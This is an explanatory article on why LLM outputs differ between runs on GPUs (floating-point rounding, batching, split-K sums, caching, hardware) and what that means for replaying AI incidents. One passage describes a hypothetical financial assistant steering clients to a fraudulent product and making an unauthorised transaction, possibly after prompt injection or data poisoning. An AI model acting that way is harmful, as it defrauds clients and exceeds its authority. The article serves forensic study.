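# Nondeterminism in GPU inference and the reconstruction of AI incidents

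## Language models on GPUs and what it means to replay an output

A large language model is a program that continues a passage of text by computing which piece of text is likely to come next, appending one piece and repeating the process. Chatbots run on these models, and so do AI agents, which are programs that let a model act through tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment system. When an agent deletes the wrong files or a chatbot gives dangerous advice, an investigator may first try to reproduce the failure by giving the recorded prompt to the same model. Sometimes the model produces a different answer, even though the prompt is identical and the model is a fixed file of numbers.

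Engineers call this nondeterminism. Some of it is intentional, because many services choose words partly at random, but it persists when that randomness is turned off. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines tested this for their 2025 article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They turned off random choice and gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model generates. From the 103rd token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

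Both are true, and the difference between them would not prompt an investigation. In an agent, though, an equally small difference can occur in a command. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on variation in AI agents, gives the example of a database query that selects either the active records or the active and pending ones.

### How a model produces one token

A program called the tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The model represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, the model multiplies the lists by matrices, which are large tables of numbers called weights, learned in training. It also mixes information between positions, a step called attention, so that the list at the last position reflects the whole text so far. After the final layer,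 the model multiplies that last list, entry by entry, by a stored list for each token in the vocabulary and adds up the products. The sum is the token's logit, or raw score.

Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case: a customer-support agent whose input is "refund order please" and whose vocabulary has only four entries, each a possible next step. After the last layer the final position holds two numbers, 1.0 and 0.5. (A real model would have thousands.) The stored list for "look up the order" is 2.0 and 1.0, so its logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The other three come out lower. A formula, the softmax, then turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that add up to one:

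$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution.

| Next step | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

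The software then chooses the next token by greedy decoding or sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score, here the lookup. It is also called temperature zero, although the formula would divide by zero at $T = 0$, so programs treat that setting as a request for greedy decoding. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one, so one different token affects the computation of every later token.

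The random draw comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but follows entirely from a starting number, the seed. If the probabilities are laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1, the draw picks the option whose stretch it lands in. At temperature 1, the lookup covers 0 to 0.637 and escalation covers 0.637 to 0.839, so a draw of 0.5 picks the lookup and a draw of 0.7 picks escalation. The same seed always gives the same draws, so sampling is exactly repeatable as long as the probabilities have not changed.

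An investigator can't always get greedy decoding by setting the temperature to zero. According to Anthropic's *migration guide* for its Claude models, Claude Opus 4.7 and later versions return an error for any non-default temperature, and on earlier models temperature zero "never guaranteed identical outputs". Other services accept the setting and ignore it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment in which language models took a graduate economics exam, quotes documentation from the Chinese company DeepSeek stating that setting a temperature on its reasoning model triggers no error and has no effect. Logs can also record a temperature that was never sent. In the experiments on financial agents in *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), the logs showed temperature zero for requests to Anthropic's models that had not included a temperature.

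### What the GPU and the server do

Nearly all the work in a layer is multiplication and addition, and most large models run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many of these calculations at once. A kernel is a program that performs one operation on a GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. A model runs a long sequence of kernels to produce a single token.

A language model produces an answer in two phases. During prefill, the GPU processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel, and the server stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache. During decode, the GPU generates the answer one token at a time, reading from the cache and adding to it. The cache saves the GPU from recomputing the whole text at every step.

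Servers also save money by processing several requests together, often from different users, as a batch. The batch changes constantly as requests arrive and finish. These changes can alter the answer to a request, though in principle they should not. The shape of the batch affects the order in which a kernel adds numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) tested 188 queries from a public test of how well models call software functions. For two of them, about one percent, the model produced a different function call when only the batch arrangement changed. That rate is tolerable in a chatbot but less so in an agent that makes thousands of calls a day.

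Batching isn't the only thing that varies. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vosti* that a server may also split a long prompt into chunks of different sizes, or discard part of the cache and recompute it when memory runs short. Here, "serving state" means everything outside the request that can affect its result, including the batch, the cache contents, the choice of kernels, the hardware and the software version.

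This explains how a deterministic server can look random. According to Thinking Machines, a server that received exactly the same set of requests again would return the same outputs. But each user controls only their own request and can't see the others. An investigator with one customer's log can't see them either, and would need a record of the other requests the server was handling at the time to replay the output.

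### Four sources of variation

Hydari and Iqbal sort the possible reasons that a re-run gives a different answer into six layers, from token sampling to the business process around the agent. For an investigation, it is enough to consider four causes.

- Deliberate sampling: the software drew a different token from the same probabilities. Greedy decoding removes this, and so does reusing the recorded seed.
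- Numerical differences: the weights and the input were the same, but the serving state was not, and the logits came out slightly different. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can alter responses significantly, even under greedy decoding.
- Changes in tools or environment: a web page, a database row, the clock or the agent's stored memory differs from what it was, so the model receives different text from some point on.
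- Changes of model version: the provider has replaced or retrained the model, sometimes under the same name.

Deterministic GPU computation removes numerical differences but not the other three causes of changed outputs. A perfectly repeatable GPU can still give a different answer if nobody saved the seed, a search engine returns new results, or the provider has updated the model. Saving the seed, in turn, doesn't remove the effect of batching. The generator will return the same random number, but a different batch can shift the token probabilities enough for that number to select a different token.

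When the same request produces different outputs, the cause is hard to identify from outside. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, reports that identical requests to a locally run model at temperature zero returned different actions. Because the weights were on disk and sampling was off, numerical differences are the most likely explanation. Deployed agents are harder to diagnose. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a proposal for tamper-evident agent records, describes an agent as a collection of parts that change independently: weights, prompts, tools, retrieved documents and software packages. Any of these could be the cause of a wrong output. When the model sits behind a company's interface, a customer who sees a changed answer has no direct way to tell an unannounced update from a rounding effect.

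### Four levels of sameness

Whether a re-run has reproduced an output depends on what has to match. There are four useful standards, from strictest to loosest.

1. Bitwise-identical logits: every raw score, at every position, is equal in every stored bit.
2. Identical tokens: the text is the same, though the scores behind it may differ in their last digits.
3. The same verdict or action: the wording differs, but the system reaches the same decision or takes the same step.
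4. The same distribution of behaviour: individual runs may disagree, but over many runs each behaviour turns up about as often as before.

Qin and colleagues base their formal definition of deterministic inference on bitwise-identical logits. Such logits guarantee identical tokens only if the token choice is also repeatable, through greedy decoding or a pseudo-random generator in the same state. Identical tokens also don't prove that the logits were identical. In the refund example, the lookup scores 1.15 higher than escalation, so an error of 0.01 in either score would not change the greedy choice and would not be visible in the text.

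How much is lost by settling for the same verdict depends heavily on the task. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) compared 50 outputs for each input in tasks where a model answers questions about documents. Exact wording differed about 1% to 7% of the time. When another language model grouped the answers by meaning, more than 99% agreed. If that model's judgments can be trusted, the variation in looking up facts in documents mostly affects wording rather than meaning.

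Replays are harder to judge for agents, because "the same action" can mean several things. Khatchadourian had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 handle 50 invented data problems, three times each. All three runs reached the same final decision on 84% of the problems, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. The runs used the provider's default settings, so sampling probably accounts for much of the variation, but the figures show that runs can reach the same decision through different steps. In one case, a record had a negative trade price. Every run ended by quarantining the record, but only the first also called the tool that escalates the problem to a human. If the complaint is that nobody raised the alarm, comparing only the final decisions would miss this difference. Comparing only tool names can miss differences too. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports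 that, across 1,140 agent runs, average consistency was 0.87 for which tools the agents called and in what order, but only 0.69 for the arguments they passed to those tools, such as an account number or a date.

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues for checking only the properties that matter to the process at hand, instead of requiring technical determinism. That seems right for a company designing a workflow, which can decide in advance what matters. It is harder to apply after an incident, because the investigator may not yet know which property mattered.

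The distributional standard has a problem too, because the apparent result depends on the number of runs. Khatchadourian considers a system that returns one label 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The chance that $k$ independent runs all agree is $0.9^k + 0.1^k$, or 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight. Someone would probably call this system stable after three runs, but probably not after eight.

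Verma's handbook *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a similar scale with three levels: byte-identical replay, stable task outcomes and stable aggregate statistics.

### Incident reconstruction and four kinds of replay

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes incident reconstruction as establishing what the system did, why it did it, and who or what is responsible.

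The paper's running example is a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. Several explanations fit. Someone may have poisoned the training data, corrupted the documents the assistant consults, or hidden instructions in text it read (prompt injection). The provider may have updated the model, or the payment tool's checks may have been too weak. With good logs, investigators can establish what happened without running the model again. To explain why it happened, they need to know what the assistant would have done with a clean document or with last month's model, which no log contains. They therefore want to run the model again, but nondeterminism complicates this.

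In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) ask developers to keep the information needed to re-simulate an incident: the model's complete inputs, its exact version, settings such as temperature and seed, and the state of the tools.

The word "replay" causes some confusion in this literature. Khatchadourian uses it for running an agent again and comparing the result with the record. Seyedkazemi Ardebili reserves it largely for rebuilding a run from stored evidence, and treats a new call to a live model as something else. Four methods go under the name, and they do quite different things:

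- A fresh re-run gives the model the recorded input again and lets it generate a new output.
- Forced replay feeds the recorded output back to the model token by token and measures the probability the model assigns to each token.
- Recorded-output replay runs the surrounding software again, but substitutes the logged model outputs and tool results for live ones.
- Resampling generates many new continuations from a recorded point, to estimate how often a behaviour occurs.

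Of these, only recorded-output replay makes no call to the model. *Chronicle* (2026), a system that turns agent failures into repeatable software tests, replayed six recorded failures this way and produced the same run each time across 20 repetitions.

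## Why the same sum can give different answers

Fresh re-runs, forced replay and resampling all call the model again, so they depend on whether the GPU repeats its arithmetic exactly. Most of that arithmetic is adding up long lists of numbers, and because of rounding, the order in which the numbers are added can change the result.

### Floating-point numbers and rounding

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. Thinking Machines gives a decimal example in which each number can have only three significant digits. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, which needs five digits, so the computer stores 1,250 and loses the 3.4.

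A binary floating-point number normally has the form

$$x = (-1)^s \times 2^e \times 1.f$$

where $s$ is the sign bit, $e$ is the exponent, which sets the scale, and $f$ is a string of fraction bits. The hardware doesn't need to store the leading 1, so a format with seven fraction bits has eight significant bits. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, a study of how NVIDIA's GPUs round, set out the formats that matter here. The gaps in the last two columns follow from the number of significant bits.

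| Format | Exponent bits | Significant bits | Gap between neighbouring numbers just above 1 | Just above 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 24 | 0.00000012 | 0.00003 |
| FP16 | 5 | 11 | 0.00098 | 0.25 |
| BF16 | 8 | 8 | 0.0078 | 2 |

BF16, a common format for running language models, covers the same range as FP32 with a third of the significant bits. FP16 is more precise than BF16 but can't represent numbers above 65,504.

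The standard rule is to round the result of each addition to the nearest number the format can hold. If the exact result lies halfway between two neighbours, the computer picks the one whose last bit is zero. An example is 256 + 1 + 1 in BF16, where the numbers available from 256 upwards are 256, 258, 260 and so on.

- Adding from the left, 256 + 1 is 257, halfway between 256 and 258. The last bit of 256 is zero, so the result is 256. Adding the second 1 gives 256 again.
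- Adding the two ones first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258, which BF16 holds exactly.

So (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the grouping can change the result. Swapping the two numbers in a single addition does not change the result.

The same thing happens with small numbers. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to the next number the format can represent, 1.0078. If 1.0 is added earlier, each small number is rounded away and the total stays at 1.0. In FP32, both orders give the same result. But when the paper adds 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, the order changes the last bits of the answer in both formats.

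### How a GPU divides a long sum

Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products, often thousands of them. Such a sum is a reduction, an operation that combines many numbers into one. A single thread could add the products in order, but a GPU has thousands of threads, so it usually splits the work among them.

*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a GPU adds numbers in three stages. Each thread first adds the values it holds. The threads in a group of 32, called a warp, then combine their subtotals. Finally, the warps combine theirs through a small shared memory. A diagram of which numbers are added together looks like a tree, with the inputs as leaves and the total at the root, and engineers call it a reduction tree.

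Every tree over $n$ numbers has $n - 1$ additions, but its shape determines how many must happen in sequence. For 1,024 numbers, a single thread does 1,023 additions in a row. If the threads add the numbers in pairs, then add the pairs, and so on, the longest chain is ten additions. The shape also affects rounding. If all 1,024 numbers are ones and every step rounds to BF16, the single thread's total stays at 256 once it gets there, because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, while adding in pairs gives the correct total of 1,024.

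Sometimes one block of threads per output isn't enough to keep the GPU busy. The kernel may then use a technique called split-K, where K is the length of the sum. It cuts the list into parts, gives each part to a different block of threads and combines the subtotals at the end. Here is a list of four numbers, 256, 1, 1 and 1, again with rounding to BF16 at each step:

| Order | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
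| Left to right | 256 + 1 → 256, then + 1 → 256, then + 1 → 256 | 256 |
| Split into two halves | 256 + 1 → 256 and 1 + 1 → 2, then 256 + 2 → 258 | 258 |
| Right to left | 1 + 1 → 2, then + 1 → 3, then + 256 → 260 | 260 |

The exact sum is 259, which BF16 can't represent. Both runs added correctly, but in different orders, so an auditor can't settle a disagreement between them just by asking which one got the arithmetic right.

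Kernels split sums to run much faster. Balusamy and Mohan (2026), in *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction*, timed one narrow multiplication on a GPU with 188 processors. Without splitting, the kernel used only three blocks of threads. Splitting each sum into eight parts raised that to 24 and reduced the time from 14.16 to 4.08 microseconds. Attention kernels similarly divide the earlier tokens among blocks of threads and then combine the partial results, according to *LLM-42* (2026), a proposal for repeatable inference.

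The number of parts a sum is split into can change the result in practice as well as in toy examples. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on six matrix shapes from real language models, with the sums split into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts. For every shape, the five settings gave five different outputs.

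### Where the differences enter

The BF16 examples exaggerate the rounding inside a modern GPU. Most matrix multiplication runs on special circuits, which NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores. They take 16-bit inputs but usually keep the running total in a more precise format. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic* (2024) quotes NVIDIA's programming guide as specifying at least single precision (FP32) for the total when the output is FP32. An FP32 total can keep increasing by 1 until it reaches 16,777,216.

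Changing the order of an FP32 sum usually makes a tiny difference. But the kernel often has to convert the finished sum back to BF16 before the next operation. This rounding removes the difference if both versions of the sum round to the same BF16 number, and makes it much larger if they lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

Balusamy and Mohan observed two runs of the same calculation produce 0.010345458984375 and 0.010345457121729851, a difference of about two billionths. The first number lay exactly on the midpoint between two BF16 values and the second just below it. After conversion to BF16, they were 0.000061 apart, about 33,000 times the original difference. The later layers of the model then received different inputs.

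### Do threads finishing in random order explain it?

In September 2025, Thinking Machines argued that a common explanation for nondeterminism, which it called the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis, misses the real cause. On this explanation, GPU threads don't always finish in the same order, so they add their results in a different order each time and the rounding changes. As an example, Thinking Machines quoted a passage in which Yuan and colleagues write that the order of a sum is "determined by thread scheduling".

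The explanation does describe kernels that use atomic addition, which adds a number to a shared total in memory without overwriting another thread's contribution. The hardware guarantees that every contribution is included, but not the order in which they are added. Cooper and colleagues tested a split-K kernel that combined its subtotals this way. They ran it 50 times on identical inputs for each of 18 combinations of matrix shape and GPU. In 15 of the combinations, every run gave a different result.

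Threads can finish in any order without changing the sum if the kernel stores each subtotal in its own place, waits for all of them, and then adds them in a fixed sequence. When Cooper and colleagues changed their kernel to do this, all 50 runs gave the same result in every case.

Thinking Machines tested its argument by multiplying the same two 2,048 by 2,048 BF16 matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and comparing every result with the first. All were bitwise identical, although each multiplication used many threads running in parallel. Thinking Machines adds that the forward pass of a language model, the computation that produces the next token, usually contains no atomic additions. There is often enough work to share out without splitting any single sum, and where a kernel does have to split one, combining the subtotals in a fixed order slows it only slightly. In Cooper and colleagues' measurements,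 the fixed-order version was 4.2% faster than the atomic one at the median. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a paper on generating GPU kernels with AI, also describes unordered atomic additions as uncommon in this setting.

The common explanation persists. In January 2026, *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues) again attributed the order of operations to whatever else is running on the GPU at the time. However, its experiments varied the other prompts in the batch, and that can change the result even if thread timing has no effect.

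Thinking Machines seems to be right about the typical case, but its test can't rule out exceptions. The test multiplies two large square matrices, which produces over four million outputs, so there is little need to split each sum. The need to split is greatest when there are few outputs.

Balusamy and Mohan found such an exception in how vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, handles LoRA. LoRA adapts a model to a task by adding a pair of small matrices to its layers instead of retraining all the weights. One of the two matrix multiplications has very few outputs, and the version of vLLM they examined splits it and combines the parts with atomic additions. They captured the inputs to 27,440 of these operations, ran each five times and compared the later runs with the first. The results differed in 97.61% of comparisons.

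The differences averaged about a hundred-millionth, but some changed the generated text. With greedy decoding and only one request on the server at a time, repeated runs produced different tokens in 17.30% of comparisons on maths problems and 14.96% on programming tasks. After the two researchers replaced the atomic additions with additions in a fixed order, the repeated runs all matched.

Atomic additions are also more common in training. Thinking Machines cites the backward pass of attention, which computes how to adjust the weights, as an operation that is significantly slower without atomic additions.

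This dispute matters for incident reconstruction because the two mechanisms require different evidence. If every kernel adds in a fixed order, an investigator who restores the full serving state should get the same bits. But if any kernel uses atomic additions, restoring that state may not be enough, because the result also depends on the order in which the threads finished, which serving logs don't normally record.

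### Why different GPU models round differently

An investigator may not have access to the kind of GPU that produced the original output. Using a different GPU model changes the arithmetic because its matrix circuits add numbers differently and the software chooses different kernels to run on it.

NVIDIA's manual describes the order of accumulation and the rounding in its tensor cores as "unspecified", according to *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025), so researchers have had to work them out by feeding in carefully chosen numbers. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) did this for eleven GPUs in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*. With 16-bit inputs, the V100, released in 2017, adds four products to the running total at once. The A100 and L40S add eight, and the newer H100 and B200 add sixteen.

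To add several numbers at once, the circuit lines up their binary digits with those of the largest number and cuts off any digits too far to the right. The A100 keeps 24 digits after the binary point and the H100 keeps 25. Badash and colleagues computed $1 - 1 + 2^{-25}$ on the A100's generation of chips and got exactly zero, because the circuit cut off the small term before the two ones cancelled. By Khattak and Mikaitis's figures, the H100 should keep that term and return $2^{-25}$, or about 0.00000003.

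These circuits are consistent, however. Badash and colleagues found no sign that the hardware reorders numbers as it runs. Their programs imitating the circuits on an ordinary processor matched the GPUs' results bit for bit on 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices.

Two experiments by Cooper and colleagues separate the effect of the circuits from the effect of the software. In the first, they ran the same kernel on the matrix circuits of an A100, an L40S and an H100. The A100 and L40S gave identical results in all nine test cases, and the H100 differed from both in all nine. In the second, they used ordinary FP32 units instead, which round each operation identically on all three GPUs, but let NVIDIA's cuBLAS library choose the kernels. The A100 and L40S then disagreed in all seven test cases.

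The bits of a result change when the kernel splits the sum in different places or uses an instruction that adds a different number of products at a time. Software also often picks different tile sizes for different GPUs, where a tile is the block of outputs that a group of threads computes together. Yang and colleagues show that resizing the output tile doesn't in itself change any bits, because each output keeps its own running total. In practice, though, these choices often change together. According to Thinking Machines, a kernel may switch to a smaller instruction when a large tile would be mostly empty.

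The cuBLAS library doesn't fully expose these choices, so Yang and colleagues found a way to detect them. They filled a row with zeros, except for a tiny number at the start and a large number followed by its negative further along. If all three fall in the same part of the sum, the tiny number is lost to rounding when the large one is added, and the output is zero. If the pair falls in a later part, it cancels separately and the tiny number remains in the output. In a sum of 576 products, the tiny number first remained when the pair reached position 192. Moving the pair further along revealed the next boundary and showed that the library had split the sum into three parts of 192.

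They used tests like this to build tables of cuBLAS's choices for three GPU models and two generations of the library. Kernels built from the tables reproduced the library's output exactly on more than 110,000 random matrix shapes, apart from 60 where a cuBLAS bug leaves out the end of the sum. They also warn that when the driver does the final compilation of a kernel, a driver update can change the bits of the result even if the program hasn't changed.

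Other software uses an autotuner, which times many versions of a kernel on the machine it is running on and keeps the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran the same search on their three GPUs, and the same version was fastest on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. When they repeated the search on a single A100, the result changed for one of the nine shapes because two versions were almost equally fast. Two identical machines can therefore use different kernels, and a single machine can switch kernels after a restart if it runs the search again.

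Some kernels instead calculate the number of parts from the number of processors on the chip. The A100, L40S and H100 that Cooper and colleagues used have 108, 142 and 114 processors. For one multiplication, a standard rule of this kind split the sum into 2 parts on the A100, 8 on the L40S and 16 on the H100.

These small differences often change the generated text. Cooper and colleagues gave three language models maths and science problems on all three GPUs, using BF16 and greedy decoding. The text differed between at least two of the GPUs for 31% to 100% of the problems, depending on the model and the test.

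The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2, one of the models Cooper and colleagues tested, inserts the current date. When a set of runs continued past midnight, the model received different prompts on different GPUs, and up to 37.6% of the problems falsely appeared to show a hardware difference. Cooper and colleagues held the date constant for their final measurements.

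## How a serving system changes the calculation between runs

Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tested what an investigator has to match, besides the weights and the recorded prompt, to reproduce a result exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that unmodified serving software gave bitwise-identical results whenever five things stayed the same: the GPU model, the software versions, the number format of the weights, the number of GPUs sharing each layer, and the batch size. The only exceptions were some models with integer weights, whose kernels used atomic additions.

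An operator fixes the first four when starting the server, but the batch size can change with every token. Some server features save time by doing the same calculation differently, and these add further state. The rest of this section follows a request through the server to show where each kind of state comes in.

### Joining a batch

A request may have to wait for a place in the batch. vLLM admits waiting requests in order of arrival. SGLang, another widely used serving program, by default admits the request with the most tokens already in its cache, according to *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026). Once a request is admitted, the shape of the batch depends on when other requests arrive, how long their prompts are and how much of each answer has been generated, according to *CoRun* (2026), a proposal for repeatable serving.

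The GPU stacks the requests in a batch as rows of one matrix. Each request adds one row during decode and one row per prompt token during prefill. The software chooses a kernel partly by the number of rows, and a different kernel may add the numbers in a different order.

Thinking Machines multiplied one row by a large matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows, and the results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The individual products were as large as a million, so the gap is far bigger than it would be in a language model. Running the script again on the same machine gives the same two results.

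The effect of batch size is irregular. Cankaya found that neighbouring sizes, such as four and five, sometimes gave identical results because the software handled both in the same way. With prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size stopped affecting prefill, but during decode, longer texts made it rarer for different batch sizes to give identical results. The attention kernel sums over all the earlier tokens, and it may divide them into more or fewer parts depending on how much other work is available to fill the GPU.

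The content of other users' prompts made no difference in any of Cankaya's experiments, so an investigator may not need those prompts. Cankaya proposes logging the batch size, which adds one integer for each forward pass.

Batching also explains why the Feynman test produced 80 different answers in 1,000 greedy runs. Thinking Machines repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order regardless of the batch. All 1,000 answers, each 1,000 tokens long, were then identical. This is good evidence that batching caused the variation, rather than threads finishing in random order.

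Sending one request at a time doesn't always make the output repeatable. Qi and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on an H100 with a batch size of one and greedy decoding. With the default attention kernels from NVIDIA's cuDNN library, repeated runs of the same prompt produced two or three different token sequences. When they disabled those kernels, every run produced the same logits and tokens.

### Splitting the prompt and guessing ahead

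A long prompt can delay the other requests in a batch, so many servers process it in chunks, which is called chunked prefill. Thinking Machines gives an example of how chunking can change a sum. An attention kernel processes tokens in blocks of 32, so it needs four blocks for 128 tokens. If the server has already processed 80 of them and the kernel handles old and new tokens separately, it needs three blocks for the 80 and two for the remaining 48. The kernel then adds up five subtotals instead of four for the same text.

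Speculative decoding also changes how many tokens the model processes at once. A small model, or a simple search for repeated phrases, predicts the next few tokens. The large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those that match its own output. A pass over several tokens rounds differently from a pass over one, so speculative decoding can change greedy output, which it would never do with exact arithmetic. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) reports that these wider passes also leave slightly different entries in the key-value cache, so going back to one token at a time doesn't restore the original calculation.

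In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) measured the effect of such features by running a small model, Qwen3 4B, on 3,380 test questions in maths, programming and general knowledge, changing one setting at a time. The figures below show how often an answer switched between right and wrong, and how often the text changed at all.

| Change | Graded answers changed | Texts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Restart only | 1.38% | 24.6% |
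| Requests in a different order | 1.72% | 29.0% |
| At most 16 requests at once, not 128 | 1.47% | 28.5% |
| Prompts split at 512 tokens | 1.60% | 29.2% |
| Prefix caching on | 1.62% | 29.6% |
| Speculative decoding, three versions | 1.63–1.78% | 29.0–29.5% |
| Key-value cache stored in 8 bits | 3.36% | 54.2% |

Overall accuracy moved by less than half a point in every case, because about as many answers became right as became wrong. Only the 8-bit cache changed clearly more answers than a new request order did. With batch-invariant kernels, all texts were identical in every row of the table except the last, for the 8-bit cache, where 3.91% of graded answers changed. An 8-bit cache stores less precise numbers, so adding them in a fixed order doesn't reproduce the original result.

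Rane tested one small model on one consumer GPU, so the percentages may not apply to a large service. But the results suggest that knowing which features were switched on won't be enough to reproduce an output, because shuffling the same requests changed outputs as much as any feature that is supposed to leave them unchanged.

### Reusing cached prefixes

An agent sends its whole conversation back to the model at every step. To avoid recomputing it, servers use prefix caching, which keeps the key-value cache from earlier requests and reuses it when a new request begins with the same text. The stored entries may differ from what the server would compute now, because it may have produced some of them one token at a time as the model wrote, whereas a recomputation would process those tokens together.

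Patodiya (2026), in *Same Request, Different Answer*, isolated this effect using 80 agent episodes, which were simulated tool-use tasks of about ten requests each. Patodiya sent one request at a time, with greedy decoding and a fixed seed, so neither batching nor sampling could vary. The study covered ten combinations of model, number format and serving program. With prefix caching off, Patodiya reran all 80 episodes in each combination and found no differences in the 800 reruns, even in the reported probability of each token.

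When Qwen2.5-7B ran on the program llama.cpp, turning the caching on changed the trajectory in 36.2% of episodes with 16-bit weights and 75.0% with weights compressed to four bits. Patodiya then repeated the comparison with the episodes in ten random orders and got averages of 37.4% for the 16-bit weights and 82.5% for the four-bit weights. Caching also changed trajectories on vLLM with 16-bit weights, in 62.5% of episodes for the same model and 53.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

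Compression could increase the divergence by producing more near-ties between tokens or by making the numerical disturbance larger. Patodiya found little change in the number of near-ties. The gap between the top two logits was less than 0.1 for about 0.6% of tokens with both four-bit and 16-bit weights. But caching typically shifted that gap by 0.16 with four-bit weights, compared with 0.028 with 16-bit.

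Patodiya tested whether the compressed weights themselves caused the extra divergence by expanding them into a 16-bit file and running them through the 16-bit kernels. The share of changed episodes fell from 81.9% to 33.4%. Most of the extra divergence therefore came from the kernels that llama.cpp uses for compressed weights. These kernels first round their inputs to eight bits, so a small difference in an input can change its rounded value. Patodiya did not test whether this rounding was the main cause.

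### What the cache remembers

Patodiya also ran the same episodes twice with caching on. Under llama.cpp's default settings, 31 of the 80 four-bit episodes differed between the two runs. Four further experiments traced these differences to what the server had stored rather than to randomness.

- Besides prefix caching, llama.cpp keeps a second store of whole conversations and searches it for the one most similar to a new request. With this store disabled, only one episode in 80 differed. It was the first one, which began with an empty cache in the first run and a used cache in the second.
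- Patodiya put a complete pass with caching off between the two runs. With the conversation store active, the share of episodes that differed rose from 38.8% to 77.5%. With it disabled, the extra pass made no difference.
- In a test on 100 maths questions, Patodiya restored the cache to a known state and answered each question twice with cached entries and twice without. Each method always agreed with itself. The two methods disagreed with each other on two questions with 16-bit weights and on 43 with four-bit weights.
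- Before each episode, Patodiya overwrote the cache with a fixed prompt. The episodes then came out the same in three different orders, across 205,472 tokens.

In these tests, the server was deterministic given the request and the state of its cache. But the request doesn't include the cache, and the response shows at most how many tokens the server reused from it. The version of vLLM that Patodiya tested left the field for that number empty. llama.cpp's command for erasing the cache returned a success message but left the stored state in place, so an investigator who trusted the message would have started the replay from the wrong state.

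Patodiya used small models on a single consumer GPU with no other traffic. On a shared service, other users' requests also fill the cache and push entries out of it, so the history would probably matter more. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the prefix cache and changing batches as reasons why SGLang can give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero.

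### Compiled code and multiple GPUs

When a server starts, it may compile parts of the model into GPU code and run an autotuner, then save the result in a compile cache. If the cache is still there after a restart, the server can load the same code. If the cache has been deleted, or the provider starts the server on a new machine, the server has to compile again and may end up with different kernels.

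Large models often need several GPUs, and how the work is divided can affect the results. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU runs some of the layers and passes its results on. No sum is split between GPUs, and Cankaya got identical results when running a model this way on one, two and four A100s. In tensor parallelism, the GPUs share the work within each layer. Each may compute part of a sum, and the parts are then added together. Replaying an output on two GPUs when the original ran on four can therefore change the rounding, even if all the GPUs are the same type.

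### Routing among experts

Many of the largest models have a mixture-of-experts design. Some of their layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called the router selects a few of them for each token. This reduces the computation needed to run the model, because most of the weights are not used at each step. The model in the Feynman test has this design.

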